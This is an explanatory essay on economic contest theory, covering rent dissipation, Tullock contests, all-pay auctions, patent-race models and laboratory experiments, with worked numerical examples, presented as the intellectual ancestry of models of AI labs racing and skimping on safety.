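# Patent Races, Tullock Contests and Rent Dissipation as Ancestors of AI Race Models

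## Prizes, rivals and the vocabulary of race models

A race model is a mathematical description of rivals who spend money, effort or time to win a prize that most of them will not get. Economists developed the basic versions between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, mainly to study firms that lobby for monopolies and firms that compete for patents. Since 2013, researchers have built the same kind of model for the development of artificial intelligence (AI), where the rivals are companies or states and rushing can cause a disaster that harms the losers and people outside the race. One ordinary race can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

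Two taxi drivers, Mina and Joe, hear over the radio that a passenger is waiting at the station. Both are already on their way there and equally far off. The trip pays $55, and either of them would do it for $15. The remaining $40 is *rent*, which means income above the least that would keep a driver and a car in this work. If both drive normally, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one of them speeds, that driver wins nine times in ten. Speeding costs $5 in fuel and tyres, and the loser does not get the $5 back. (The figures here and below are only for illustration.)

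Economists call this a *contest*, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and losers don't get back what they spent. The *contest success function* is the rule that turns everyone's spending into each rival's chance of winning. Here the odds are fifty-fifty at equal speeds and nine to one when only one driver speeds.

If both drive normally, Mina can expect half of $40, or $20. If she alone speeds, she can expect nine tenths of $40 minus the $5 cost of speeding, or $31, and Joe's expectation drops to $4. If Joe speeds too, their chances are even again and each can expect $15. Neither would then slow down alone, because that driver's expectation would fall from $15 to $4. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash: a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep to theirs. It need not be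 good for the people in it, and here Mina and Joe could each have expected $20 if neither had sped. Instead they spend $10 between them competing for $40, so *rent dissipation*, the share of the prize that the spending uses up, is a quarter.

The size of the prize matters less here than the *prize gap*, the winner's payoff minus the loser's. Suppose the taxi company splits the same $40 rent so that the first driver to arrive gets $25 and the other gets $15. Speeding raises a driver's chance of arriving first by 40 percentage points whatever the other driver does. That is worth 40 percent of the $10 gap, or $4, which does not cover the fuel, so both drive normally.

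In the cases that first interested economists, the prize was *monopoly profit*, the rent a firm earns from having a market to itself. If a patent lets a drug company charge $10 for a pill that competing makers would sell for $2, the company earns $8 of monopoly profit on every pill. The law professor Richard Posner explained in a working paper, *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), that customers who keep buying lose exactly what the monopolist gains. Other customers switch to substitutes, and no one gains what they lose.

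### What one rival gains and what the group gains

Speeding is also dangerous. An *externality* is an effect of someone's choice on other people that the chooser does not take into account. Suppose that each speeding driver adds a small chance of a crash, with an expected cost of $2 to Mina, $2 to Joe and $6 to pedestrians, and that the passenger would value an earlier pick-up at $3. The table shows the changes, in expected dollars, when Mina speeds and Joe does not.

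| | Mina | Mina and Joe together | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the $40 | +16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel and tyres | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Danger to the two drivers | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Danger to pedestrians | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Earlier pick-up for the passenger | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Total | +9 | −9 | −12 |

Speeding gains Mina $9 but costs Joe $18, so the pair loses $9. Of Joe's $18 loss, $16 is money that Mina expects to take from him and $2 is the danger she puts on him. The station still has only one passenger and one fare, however fast they drive. Joe also gains $9 by speeding, whether or not Mina does, so both speed and each ends up with $11 instead of $20.

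The *joint optimum* is the set of choices that maximises the rivals' combined payoff. For Mina and Joe it is normal driving. The *social optimum* maximises everyone's combined payoff, and with these figures it is also normal driving. The two can differ if, for example, the passenger has to reach a hospital and an earlier pick-up is worth $30 to her. One speeding car then produces a net gain of $15 across everyone, while the two drivers together still lose $9. A pact between Mina and Joe to drive normally would then benefit them at her expense. Consumers waiting for a new drug are in her position, which is why economists worry about agreements between competitors. A pact could also lead to too much speed, because it leaves out the pedestrians, and drivers who cared little about their own safety might agree on a speed far too high for the street.

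Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the same accounting to AI laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning the commercial prize and enjoys whatever it wins earlier. It also adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share, but it counts only its own part of that added risk, which is one third if there are three equal labs. Gan calls the failure to count the rest the *hazard externality*. If all the labs speed up together, their relative odds and the size of the prize stay the same, so the group gains only from earlier arrival and must weigh that gain against all of the added danger. Gan's benchmark is a common rule for all labs that maximises their joint payoff. Gan notes that this is not a social optimum, because it leaves out consumers' gains and any losses that fall outside the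 labs.

### Time and danger as rates

Even a firm without rivals gains from arriving earlier, because of *discounting*. If r is the yearly discount rate, a payoff V that arrives after t years is worth V·e^(−rt) today. At a rate of 5 percent, $100 million is worth about $61 million now if it arrives in ten years and about $64 million if it arrives in nine. The firm would therefore pay up to about $3 million today to make its discovery in year nine instead of year ten. Rivals who acted as a single firm would have the same motive, so the pace that maximizes their joint payoff is not necessarily slow.

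A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant at h, the probability that the event occurs within a time t is 1 − e^(−ht). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month lasts a year. The monthly rates add up to 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent, because a catastrophe can happen for the first time only once. Patent-race models apply hazard rates to discoveries and rely on adding the rates of independent firms. A firm whose research succeeds at a constant rate of 0.25 a year waits four years for its discovery on average. With a second, independent firm of the same kind, the rates add to 0.5, and the first discovery by either firm comes after two years on average.

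*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research may end the profits of both, and adds the hazard rate of disaster to the discount rate. A firm that discounts at 5 percent and faces a lasting 3 percent yearly hazard of ruin values the future as if it discounted at 8 percent, so $100 million ten years away is worth about $45 million to it instead of $61 million. The firm's calculations therefore include the danger to itself but not the danger to everyone else.

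### From Tullock to the AI papers of 2026

This line of work begins in 1967 with *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted by Springer in 2008) by Gordon Tullock, an American law professor who worked among economists. Tullock remarked that economists' estimates of what monopolies and tariffs cost society were small for practices the profession normally deplored. Arnold Harberger had put the loss from monopoly in the United States of the 1950s at about 0.1 percent of gross national product, according to Econlib's short biography *Gordon Tullock*. Such estimates counted the harm to buyers whom the high price drives away but treated the monopolist's profit as a mere transfer. Tullock added what people spend trying to obtain that transfer.

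Anne Krueger named the practice rent-seeking in a 1974 paper on import licences. India allotted some licences in proportion to a firm's production capacity, so a firm could profit from building plant it did not need. Posner's working paper dates from the same year, and the published article from 1975. Posner assumed that would-be monopolists keep spending until the last dollar raises the expected value of the monopoly by one dollar. He also assumed constant costs, and together the two assumptions make the spending equal to the entire monopoly profit. This is complete rent dissipation, compared with the quarter that Mina and Joe dissipated. Much of the later theory of contests is about what share of the rent is dissipated.

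Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) brought research into this literature. Each of several identical firms in his model pays once for a research programme, the payment sets its hazard rate of discovery, and the first to succeed takes the prize. Because firms ignore the losses their speed causes rivals, each invests more than the joint optimum, and too many enter. Lee and Wilde (1980) reworked the model in a paper with the same main title. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed, also in 1980, that competition can make research faster than is best for society. Tullock's "Efficient Rent Seeking", published that year, contains the formula for a rival's chance of winning that now carries his name. In papers from 1981 to 1983, Jennifer Reinganum let firms vary their research effort during the race.

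*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the early AI model that later authors cite most. In the model, teams can reach the first powerful AI sooner by skimping on safety. It did not come out of the economists' work on contests and patents, and the report's seven references include none of that work. The model closely resembles that work, but this is not evidence that it derives from it. A journal version appeared in 2016.

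The economists who took up AI races in 2026 do state their ancestry. In *Racing to Ruin*, dated July, Fudenberg and Koh name Loury, Lee and Wilde, Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Reinganum as the early models of competition to develop a technology. Their leading example divides profits between the firms by a rule of Tullock's type, and they cite Armstrong and his co-authors for the AI race itself. A second paper followed in September, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. It gives the same four patent-race ancestors and states the difference: in the new model, research creates a hazard of disaster that all the firms share. Gan writes that the analysis "builds on patent races" and cites Loury, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, among others. Both Gan and the September paper also cite Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which firms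 divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people across most tasks.)

Rivals who share a danger must also choose how much *precaution* to take, meaning how much time, money or computing power to spend on lowering the chance of harm instead of arriving sooner. The taxi race does not show that rivals will always take too little. A large prize gap rewards the rival who skimps, but a disaster that ruins everybody also ruins the winner, which gives each rival a selfish reason for care. In the September model by Fudenberg and Koh, this reason is strong enough, when the risk is high, to make both firms hold back without any agreement. Which incentive is stronger depends on the size of the prize gap, how much of the danger falls on the rivals themselves, and whether each can see what the others are doing. The question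 is therefore how much precaution rivals will take when the winner takes most, and how far that amount lies from their joint optimum and from the social optimum.

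## How a Tullock contest turns a prize into spending

Mina and Joe could choose only between two speeds. Rivals who lobby an official or pay for research can spend any amount, so a model of them needs a contest success function that covers every combination of amounts. The most widely used one comes from Tullock's "Efficient Rent Seeking". If there are n rivals and rival i spends x_i, that rival wins with probability

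x_i^m / (x_1^m + x_2^m + … + x_n^m).

If nobody spends anything, each of the n contestants has a 1/n chance of winning. When m = 1, the contest works like a raffle, so a contestant who holds 60 of the 90 tickets has a two-in-three chance of winning.

The exponent m is the contest's *decisiveness*, or how strongly outspending a rival raises the chance of winning. The odds between two rivals equal the ratio of their spending, raised to the power m. If one spends $60 and the other $30, the bigger spender wins 50 percent of the time at m = 0, 59 percent at m = 0.5, 67 percent at m = 1, 80 percent at m = 2 and 97 percent at m = 5. In *Contest functions*, a survey of such rules, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) describe contests with a low m as noisy, because the outcome depends mostly on luck rather than spending.

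### From the rule to the amounts

Take n equal rivals who each value the prize at V dollars. Write S for the sum of the other rivals' x^m. Rival i's expected payoff is the chance of winning times the prize, minus the spending:

V · x_i^m / (x_i^m + S) − x_i.

Another dollar is worth spending as long as it adds more than a dollar to the first term. At the best amount the last dollar adds exactly one dollar. Differentiating the first term turns this into

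V · m · x_i^(m−1) · S / (x_i^m + S)² = 1.

All the rivals face the same condition, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which everyone spends the same amount x. Then S equals (n−1)·x^m, and the bracket in the denominator equals n·x^m. After substitution, all but one of the powers of x cancel:

V · m · (n−1) / (n² · x) = 1, so x = m(n−1)V / n².

Together the n rivals spend n times as much, which is m(n−1)V / n.

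With two rivals, a prize of $100 and m = 1, the formula gives $25 each. If one rival spends $25, the other can raise its chance of winning from 49.0 to 50 percent by spending $25 instead of $24, which is worth $1.02. Spending a further dollar raises the chance to 51.0 percent, which is worth only 98 cents, so the other rival does best to stop at $25. The table gives the results for the same prize and m.

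| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 3 | $22.22 | $66.67 | $11.11 |
| 5 | $16.00 | $80.00 | $4.00 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $90.00 | $1.00 |

As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but total spending rises because a newcomer adds more than the others cut. Because the prize is $100, the third column also gives rent dissipation in percent. The rivals would do best as a group if nobody spent anything and chance decided who won the $100. That isn't an equilibrium, because any one of them could then win the prize for certain by spending a single cent. Whether the spending is also a loss to society depends on what the money buys. A bribe, for example, transfers money to someone else.

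In the contest between two rivals, each spends $25 for an even chance of winning $100. The average dollar returns $2 in expected winnings and the last dollar returns only $1, so each rival expects a profit of $25. Posner's rivals expect no profit because, with constant costs, the average dollar returns no more than the last one.

Total spending is also proportional to m and to V. Two rivals competing for $100 spend a total of $25 at m = 0.5 and $75 at m = 1.5. If the loser also gets a payoff, V is the gap between the two payoffs, because each rival is sure of at least the loser's payoff. With m = 1, two rivals spend a total of $10 if the winner gets $60 and the loser gets $40, compared with $50 if the winner takes all $100. Harm to the loser widens the gap and raises spending in proportion.

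### Where the formula breaks down

In the symmetric equilibrium, each rival's expected net gain is V·[n − m(n−1)] / n². It falls to zero when m reaches n/(n−1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. At that value, the rivals together spend exactly the value of the prize. Above it, the formula gives each rival an expected loss. With m = 3, two rivals would each spend $75 for an even chance of $100, and each would do better to spend nothing. The formula doesn't rule this out because it is derived with calculus, which compares each amount only with nearby amounts and not with zero.

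Quitting is not an equilibrium either. If one rival quits, the other can cut spending to a few cents, which gives the quitter a reason to return. Game theorists solve such cases with *mixed strategies*, in which each rival picks an amount at random, using probabilities that give no rival a reason to choose differently. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) brings together the earlier results for equal rivals at every value of m. The expected gain follows the formula above when m is below n/(n−1). From that value upwards it is zero, so on average the rivals spend the whole prize.

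This holds when equal rivals all follow the same strategy, but they may not. Suppose three rivals compete for $100 at m = 1.8, which is above the limit of 1.5 for three rivals but below the limit of 2 for two. Two of them can spend $45 each while the third stays out, because any amount the third spent would cost more than it returned. The two who compete then keep $10 of the prize between them. Higher decisiveness can therefore drive a rival out and leave some of the rent unspent.

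An equilibrium in fixed amounts is less certain to exist if m differs between rivals, as it might if one firm's research responds more strongly to money than another's. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes contests with individual exponents between 1 and 2 that have such an equilibrium only if a certain numerical problem has a solution, and some of these contests have no such equilibrium.

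### When the highest spender wins for certain

As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest spender wins for certain, however small its lead, and everyone pays. Economists have used it to model lobbying, election campaigns and research races. Armstrong and his co-authors likewise let the leading AI team win for certain, but their teams give up safety instead of money.

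Suppose two lobbyists each value a licence at $100. If one were sure to spend $40, the other would spend $40.01 and win. The first would then prefer to spend $40.02, and they would keep outspending each other until another raise would cost more than the licence is worth and one of them does better by spending nothing. The other can then cut back to a cent, which gives the one who dropped out a reason to spend again. Equal amounts are not stable either, because spending one cent more would turn an even chance into a certain win, so no pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium.

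The solution is for each lobbyist to spend a random amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Against such a rival, a lobbyist who spends $30 wins 30 percent of the time, for an expected prize of $30, and one who spends $80 wins 80 percent of the time, for an expected prize of $80. Every amount yields an average net gain of zero, so neither lobbyist can do better than choosing at random. Each spends $50 on average, so together they spend an average of $100, the full value of the licence.

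*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that this average holds for any number of equal rivals who know what the prize is worth to one another. With two rivals there is only one equilibrium, but with three or more there are infinitely many. Three lobbyists may all draw their spending from the same distribution and spend $33.33 each on average, or one may stay out while the other two compete, with many cases in between. The expected total is $100 in all of them, but the total in a single contest varies widely. Two lobbyists who follow the equilibrium spend more than $100 between them half of the time, so a total above the value of the prize does not prove that anyone miscalculated.

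Rivals spend less when they value the prize differently. Hillman and Riley solved this case in 1989, and Baye and his colleagues restate the solution. Suppose Ann values the licence at $100 and Ben values it at $60. Ben will never spend more than $60, so Ann never needs to. In equilibrium, Ann picks her spending at random, with every amount between $0 and $60 equally likely. Ben spends nothing 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks the same way.

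| | Average spending | Chance of winning | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (values the licence at $100) | $30 | 70% | $40 |
| Ben (values the licence at $60) | $18 | 30% | $0 |

Together they spend $48 on average, less than the $60 that two people like Ben would spend. Ann's net gain equals the difference between the two valuations, and she could secure it by spending $60 every time. A third lobbyist who valued the licence at $50 would stay out. If the third valued it at $60, as Ben does, there would again be many equilibria, with different totals. Baye and colleagues showed that spending is highest when only one of the two weaker rivals takes part. If both take part and behave alike, the formulas from Baye and colleagues give a total of about $46, so an extra competitor can reduce spending.

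Ben's lower valuation can also represent lower ability. If the licence is worth $100 to him too, but each unit of effort costs him $1.67 instead of Ann's $1, he chooses the same effort as before.

The raffle rule, m = 1, produces a similar pattern. Ann would spend $23.44 and Ben $14.06, a total of $37.50 instead of the $50 that two people like Ann would spend. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. The weaker rival spends less because the odds are poor, which lets the stronger one spend less too. An official who profits from the lobbying would want to counteract this. Counting each of Ben's dollars as $1.67 would make the odds even and raise the total to $40. According to Jia and colleagues, Nti proved in 2004 that favouring the weaker side in this way draws the most spending from two unequal rivals within a broad class of rules.

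### Reasons for using Tullock's rule

The amounts above depend on a formula that Tullock proposed without deriving it from anything more basic. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derived it from *axioms*, general conditions that a contest might reasonably satisfy. The most important is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds between two rivals depend only on what those two spend. If three rivals spend $60, $30 and $10 and m = 1, their chances of winning are 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the third withdraws, the odds between the other two remain two to one. Under Tullock's formula, multiplying everyone's spending by the same number also leaves the odds unchanged, so they are the same for $6 against $3 as for $6 million against $3 million.

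Neither condition is true of every contest. Suppose two drug companies are working on the same compound and a third is working on a different one. If one of the pair gives up, the other probably gains most of the quitter's chance of winning. Tullock's rule would instead divide that chance between the two remaining companies in proportion to their existing chances.

A different justification starts from luck in research. Baye and Hoppe (2003), as summarised by Jia and his co-authors, model firms whose experiments each yield a design of random quality, and the firm with the best design wins. If all experiments draw from the same distribution of designs, each is equally likely to produce the best one, so a firm that runs 60 of the 90 experiments has a two-in-three chance of winning. This is Tullock's rule with m = 1. Baye and Hoppe also showed that a patent race becomes a Tullock contest as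 the discount rate approaches zero, provided that m is no greater than 1. Such a race therefore avoids the values of m at which the formula breaks down.

None of these arguments gives the value of m for a particular industry, so researchers have to estimate it. One obstacle that Jia and colleagues discuss is *endogeneity*, which here means that spending may itself respond to the chance of winning. A firm may spend more because it already expects to win, and a researcher who overlooked this would attribute the win to the spending rather than to the firm's better starting position.

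Skaperdas also derived a *difference form*, in which the chances depend on how many dollars separate the rivals. In a common version, the odds of rival 1 against rival 2 are e^(k(x_1 − x_2)) to one, where k measures decisiveness. With k = 0.1, a rival who spends $2 against $1 wins 52.5 percent of the time, and so does a rival who spends $101 against $100. Under Tullock's rule with m = 1, the rival who spends $2 wins 67 percent of the time and the one who spends $101 wins just over 50 percent. A rival who spends nothing against an opponent's $10 wins 27 percent of the time under the difference form but never wins under Tullock's rule.

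The choice between the two forms affects whether rivals spend anything at all. Under the difference form, with a $100 prize, k of 0.02 and two rivals who have spent nothing, a first dollar would raise a rival's chance of winning by half a percentage point. That is worth 50 cents, so neither spends anything. If k is 0.1, an extra dollar is worth about $2.50 whenever the two have spent equal amounts, however large, so no equal amounts can be an equilibrium. Under Tullock's rule, the rivals cannot both spend nothing in equilibrium, because either could then win the whole prize by spending a cent. Jia and his co-authors report that several models with the difference form have no equilibrium in fixed amounts, and they give this as a reason economists use it less. Some of the appeal of Tullock's rule is thus mathematical convenience, and the prediction that rivals always spend something comes partly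 from the formula.

### Contests in the laboratory

Economists have run contests with paid volunteers since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, students play in small anonymous groups. Each round, every student receives, say, 100 tokens and may spend any number of them on a chance to win a prize worth 100 tokens. A computer picks the winner at random, and each student's chance of winning equals their share of the group's spending, which is Tullock's rule with m = 1. Losers do not get back the tokens they spent. Many experiments change the groups between rounds so that students can't form lasting pacts. At the end, the experimenter exchanges tokens for cash.

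With two students to a group, the equilibrium is 25 tokens each. Sheremeta (2018) reports in *Experimental Research on Contests*, a short review, that students commonly spend significantly more than this. In a 2013 review of 30 experiments, Sheremeta found a median excess of 72 percent. At that rate, two students would spend 43 tokens each, or 86 in total, on a prize of 100. Three students would spend about 115 tokens in total and lose money on average.

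The table of equilibrium amounts is a better guide to how spending changes than to its level. According to Sheremeta, experiments support most of the theory's predictions about the direction of change, including the effects of a larger prize, the number of rivals and discouragement. The table is a poor guide to individual behavior. Students in identical positions choose very different amounts, and the same student's choice varies from round to round, although the theory predicts 25 tokens every time.

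Overspending also depends on the kind of contest. Davis and Reilly (1998) found it in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998) did not find it with only two. It also tends to be smaller in rank-order tournaments, in which each competitor's performance is their effort plus a random amount, and the best performance wins.

One explanation is that people enjoy winning. In an experiment that Sheremeta published in 2010, about 40 percent of the students spent tokens on a prize worth nothing. If winning brings a pleasure worth w tokens, each player's equilibrium spending in a two-player contest rises to (100 + w)/4. To explain spending of 43 tokens each, w would have to be 72, almost three quarters of the prize.

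People may also want to do better than the other person. A student who counts each dollar the rival earns as a 72-cent loss would also spend 43 tokens, so average spending cannot distinguish this motive from liking to win for its own sake. But a student who only wants to end up ahead has no reason to spend tokens on the worthless prize. Spending on it therefore suggests that some students like winning itself, although boredom or a wish to do what the experimenter seemed to expect could have the same effect.

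Simple mistakes probably also contribute, because they reduce a student's expected gain only modestly. Against a rival who spends 25 tokens, a student who also spends 25 can expect to gain 25. Spending 35 lowers the expected gain to 23.3, and spending 45 lowers it to 19.3. A careless student can spend at most 25 tokens too little but as many as 75 too much, so random mistakes raise the average. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014) varied the size of the groups and found that models with random errors fitted their data well. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) replaced the lottery with a division of the prize in proportion to spending. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged, yet average spending moved closer to it. Part of the excess therefore seems to come from the lottery itself, either because people misjudge their chances or because they enjoy winning.

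In most experiments, practice reduces overspending but doesn't eliminate it. One contest in Sheremeta's 2010 experiment had two stages, with first-stage winners advancing to the second, and practice reduced overspending only in the first stage. Companies have analysts and spend their own money, which may make them more careful than students with free tokens. But a company may run a particular race only once, with no earlier rounds to teach it that it spends too much.

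## How a patent race sets the speed of research

In a Tullock contest the prize exists from the start, and spending affects only who wins it. In a patent race, research spending also affects when the prize arrives. A drug company that doubles its laboratory budget improves its odds against a competitor and also brings the drug to market sooner. Loury's model includes both effects.

Each firm in the model pays a lump sum x on the first day, and the payment buys a hazard rate of discovery, h(x). The rate fixes only the average wait, and a firm may succeed in the first week or only after a decade. At low levels of spending each further dollar may add more to the rate than the one before, because a half-equipped laboratory is of little use. Past some level, each further dollar adds less. The first firm to succeed takes a prize worth V on the day of the discovery, and the others get nothing. (Loury's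 own V is a yearly income that lasts for ever. The V used here is the value of that income on the day it starts.)

### What a racer gains from a higher rate

Call the firm's own rate h and its rivals' combined rate a. The race is still open at time t if neither the firm nor any rival has succeeded, which has a probability of e^(−(a+h)t). The firm's chance of succeeding in the next short interval dt is then h·dt, and a prize won at time t is worth V·e^(−rt) today. The firm's expected prize is the product of these terms, added up over every future moment:

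∫ V·e^(−rt) · h · e^(−(a+h)t) dt = V·h / (a + r + h).

Subtracting the lump sum gives the firm's payoff, V·h/(a + r + h) − x.

The discount rate is added to the rivals' rates in the denominator, so discounting lowers the firm's expected prize exactly as much as an extra rival with a rate of r would. Suppose the prize is $10 million, the discount rate is 10 percent, and there are two firms with rates of 0.5. Each firm's expected prize is then $10 million × 0.5/1.1, or about $4.5 million, compared with $5 million without discounting.

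As in Tullock's contest, the firm stops where the last dollar returns exactly a dollar. One more dollar raises its rate by h′(x), the slope of h, and differentiating the payoff gives the condition

V · h′(x) · (a + r) / (a + r + h)² = 1.

Now suppose that one owner runs all n firms. The owner has no interest in which of them wins, so the payoff to maximise is V·nh/(nh + r) − nx. The best x, which is the joint optimum, satisfies

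V · h′(x) · r / (nh + r)² = 1.

If all n firms spend the same amount, a + h equals nh, and the two conditions differ only in the numerator, which is a + r for the racer and r for the owner. The r term measures the gain from having the prize earlier. The a term measures the gain from the prize going to the racer instead of a rival. The owner leaves out a because the rivals' expected prizes shrink by exactly that amount. At the level of spending where the owner would stop, a racer with at least one rival still profits from another dollar, so racers always spend more than the joint optimum.

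### A race worked through

Two laboratories are looking for the same drug. The patent will be worth $10 million on the day of discovery, and the discount rate is 10 percent. A lab that chooses a discovery rate of h per year pays h² million dollars and waits 1/h years on average. An average wait of one year therefore costs $1 million, and an average wait of six months costs $4 million.

It is easiest to let each lab choose its rate directly. A slightly higher rate costs 2h per unit, so a lab stops where

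10(a + 0.1) / (a + 0.1 + h)² = 2h.

In the symmetric equilibrium a equals h, and the equation has a single positive solution, h ≈ 1.117. Each lab spends 1.117², or about $1.25 million. The two rates add to 2.23, so the first discovery comes after 0.45 years on average. As a check, a lab facing a rival with this rate can expect a net gain of $3.54 million if it spends $1.25 million, compared with $3.51 million if it spends $1 million and $3.52 million if it spends $1.5 million.

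A common owner would split the labs' combined rate H evenly, because doubling a lab's rate quadruples its cost. Two labs each running at H/2 cost H²/2 in total, and the best H solves 10 · 0.1/(H + 0.1)² = H, which gives H ≈ 0.934. The table compares the outcomes, including those for one lab and for five.

| | Each spends ($m) | All spend together ($m) | Average wait (years) | Joint payoff ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
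| One lab alone | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.37 | 8.26 |
| Two labs, coordinated | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 8.60 |
| Two labs, racing | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0.45 | 7.08 |
| Five labs, coordinated | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 8.95 |
| Five labs, racing | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.23 | 5.85 |

The two labs get the drug about seven months sooner by racing than they would under a common owner. The earlier date is worth $0.54 million to the pair but costs them an extra $2.06 million. Each lab still has a good reason to pay, because at the equilibrium 92 percent of what it gains from a little more speed comes out of its rival's expected prize and only 8 percent comes from earlier arrival.

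An agreement to slow down would be fragile for the same reason. Suppose the labs promise to spend $0.22 million each, which would give each an expected payoff of $4.3 million. If one lab breaks the promise, it does best by spending $1.13 million, which raises its expected payoff to $5.4 million and lowers the other lab's to $2.6 million.

The coordinated rows show that extra labs can be useful. Five labs earn more than two, and two earn more than one, because several small programmes reach a given combined rate more cheaply than one large programme. This relies on Loury's assumption that the labs' discoveries are independent, so a second lab adds another chance of success. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, weighs the gain from parallel attempts against the waste of duplicated effort, and argues that the balance depends on whether firms have different ideas about how to solve the problem.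 If both labs were testing the same compound in the same way, the second would add cost without speeding up the discovery, and a common owner would close it.

When the combined rate a of a lab's rivals rises, the lab spends more if its own rate h is higher than a + r and less if h is lower. In the example, a lab with no rival spends $0.53 million. Its best amount rises to $1.25 million when the combined rival rate is about 1.02, and falls if that rate goes higher. With two or more equal racers, a is at least as large as h, so each newcomer makes the others cut back. The cuts are too small to offset the newcomer's own research, so the discovery always comes sooner.

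### Paying until somebody succeeds

Loury's firms pay everything on the first day. This suits a firm that has to build a plant, but much of the cost of research is salaries, and a lab can stop paying them when a rival gets the patent. Lee and Wilde therefore let x be a yearly cost that each firm pays until somebody succeeds. The firm may also pay a fixed cost F at the start. Its payoff becomes

(V·h − x) / (a + r + h) − F.

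The rivals' rate a now appears in the denominator of the firm's costs as well as its prize. Fast rivals make the firm less likely to win, but they also shorten the time it has to pay for research. Each firm therefore spends more per year as rivals join, which reverses Loury's result about individual spending.

Suppose the prize is still $10 million and the discount rate 10 percent, but there is no fixed cost and a rate of h costs 20h² million dollars a year. Two racing labs spend $0.71 million a year each and wait 2.7 years on average. Five labs spend $1.01 million a year each and wait 0.9 years. Each lab's average total spending over the race, however, falls from $1.9 million with two labs to $0.9 million with five. Whether spending per firm rises or falls with the number of rivals therefore depends on whether it means yearly or total spending.

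The reversal makes sense because a lab that makes the discovery gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, which is worth less when more labs compete. With two labs, that place is worth $2.46 million, so a discovery leaves the lab $7.54 million better off. With five labs, it is worth about $1 million, so a discovery leaves the lab about $9 million better off, which justifies a larger yearly budget.

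Loury's finding that racers spend more than the joint optimum holds whether they pay for research up front or year by year. A common owner of the two labs in this example would spend $0.27 million a year on each and wait 4.3 years instead of 2.7. A study that found firms raising their research budgets as competitors arrived would count against Loury's lump-sum version, but it could not settle whether they were spending too much, because both versions predict overspending.

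### Budgets that change during the race

Firms in both models choose a level of spending at the start and keep to it. In her survey *The timing of innovation*, Reinganum (1989) treats her 1982 race as a more general model because firms can change their spending at any moment and respond to rivals. In that model, the patent may also protect the winner only in part.

This freedom alone does not make spending vary. With a constant hazard rate, a lab that has searched for two years without success is no nearer to a discovery than one that started this morning. If its prize, costs and rivals are also unchanged, it faces the same choice every day. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, attributes the changes in effort over time in Reinganum's earlier papers to the assumptions that competition ends on a fixed date and that firms discount their costs but not the prize. If the race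 has no deadline and firms discount the prize too, they hold their effort constant, as in Lee and Wilde.

Both assumptions shift effort towards the end. If firms discount costs but not the prize, a dollar spent next year counts for less than a dollar spent today but buys the same chance of winning. As a deadline approaches, a place in the race loses value, so a firm gains more from making the discovery. Suppose the two labs that pay by the year know that nobody can win after a certain date. Long before that date, each spends $0.71 million a year, as it would without a deadline. On the last day, its place in the race is worth nothing, so a discovery would gain it the full $10 million, and its spending reaches a rate of $1.25 million a year.

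Doraszelski calls this dependence on time "somewhat artificial", which is probably right for a race with no natural end. But if a race has a deadline, such as the end of a grant or the date a regulator stops accepting applications, the rise in spending is a meaningful prediction. The constant hazard rate is harder to defend, because laboratories learn from failed experiments, so one can be ahead of another before either has found anything.

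### How the race becomes a Tullock contest

Loury's payoff differs from Tullock's only in the discount rate, r. As r approaches zero, the expected prize V·h/(a + r + h) becomes V·h/(a + h), which is the prize multiplied by the firm's share of the combined discovery rate. If the firm's discovery rate is a power of its spending, h = x^m, that share equals its chance of winning under Tullock's rule. In both models the firm spends x whether or not it wins. Baye and Hoppe (2003) established the link formally in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*. In a race, their condition that m be no greater than 1 means that doubling a lab's spending at most doubles its discovery rate.

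In the worked race, each lab's rate is the square root of its spending, so m is 0.5. Tullock's formula, m(n − 1)V/n², ignores discounting and gives $1.25 million each for two labs and $0.80 million each for five. With discounting at 10 percent, the exact figures are $1.248 million and $0.787 million. The approximation is close because the discount rate has the same effect as an extra rival's rate, and 0.1 is small beside the two labs' combined rate of 2.23. Even at a discount rate of 100 percent a year, two labs would spend $1.12 million each.

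In Tullock's formula with m = 0.5, total spending rises toward half of the prize as more labs join the race. Ten labs spend $4.4 million on the $10 million patent, and no number of labs would spend more than $5 million. Every racer can therefore expect a small profit, however many there are. Loury found that this holds generally when research has diminishing returns from the first dollar.

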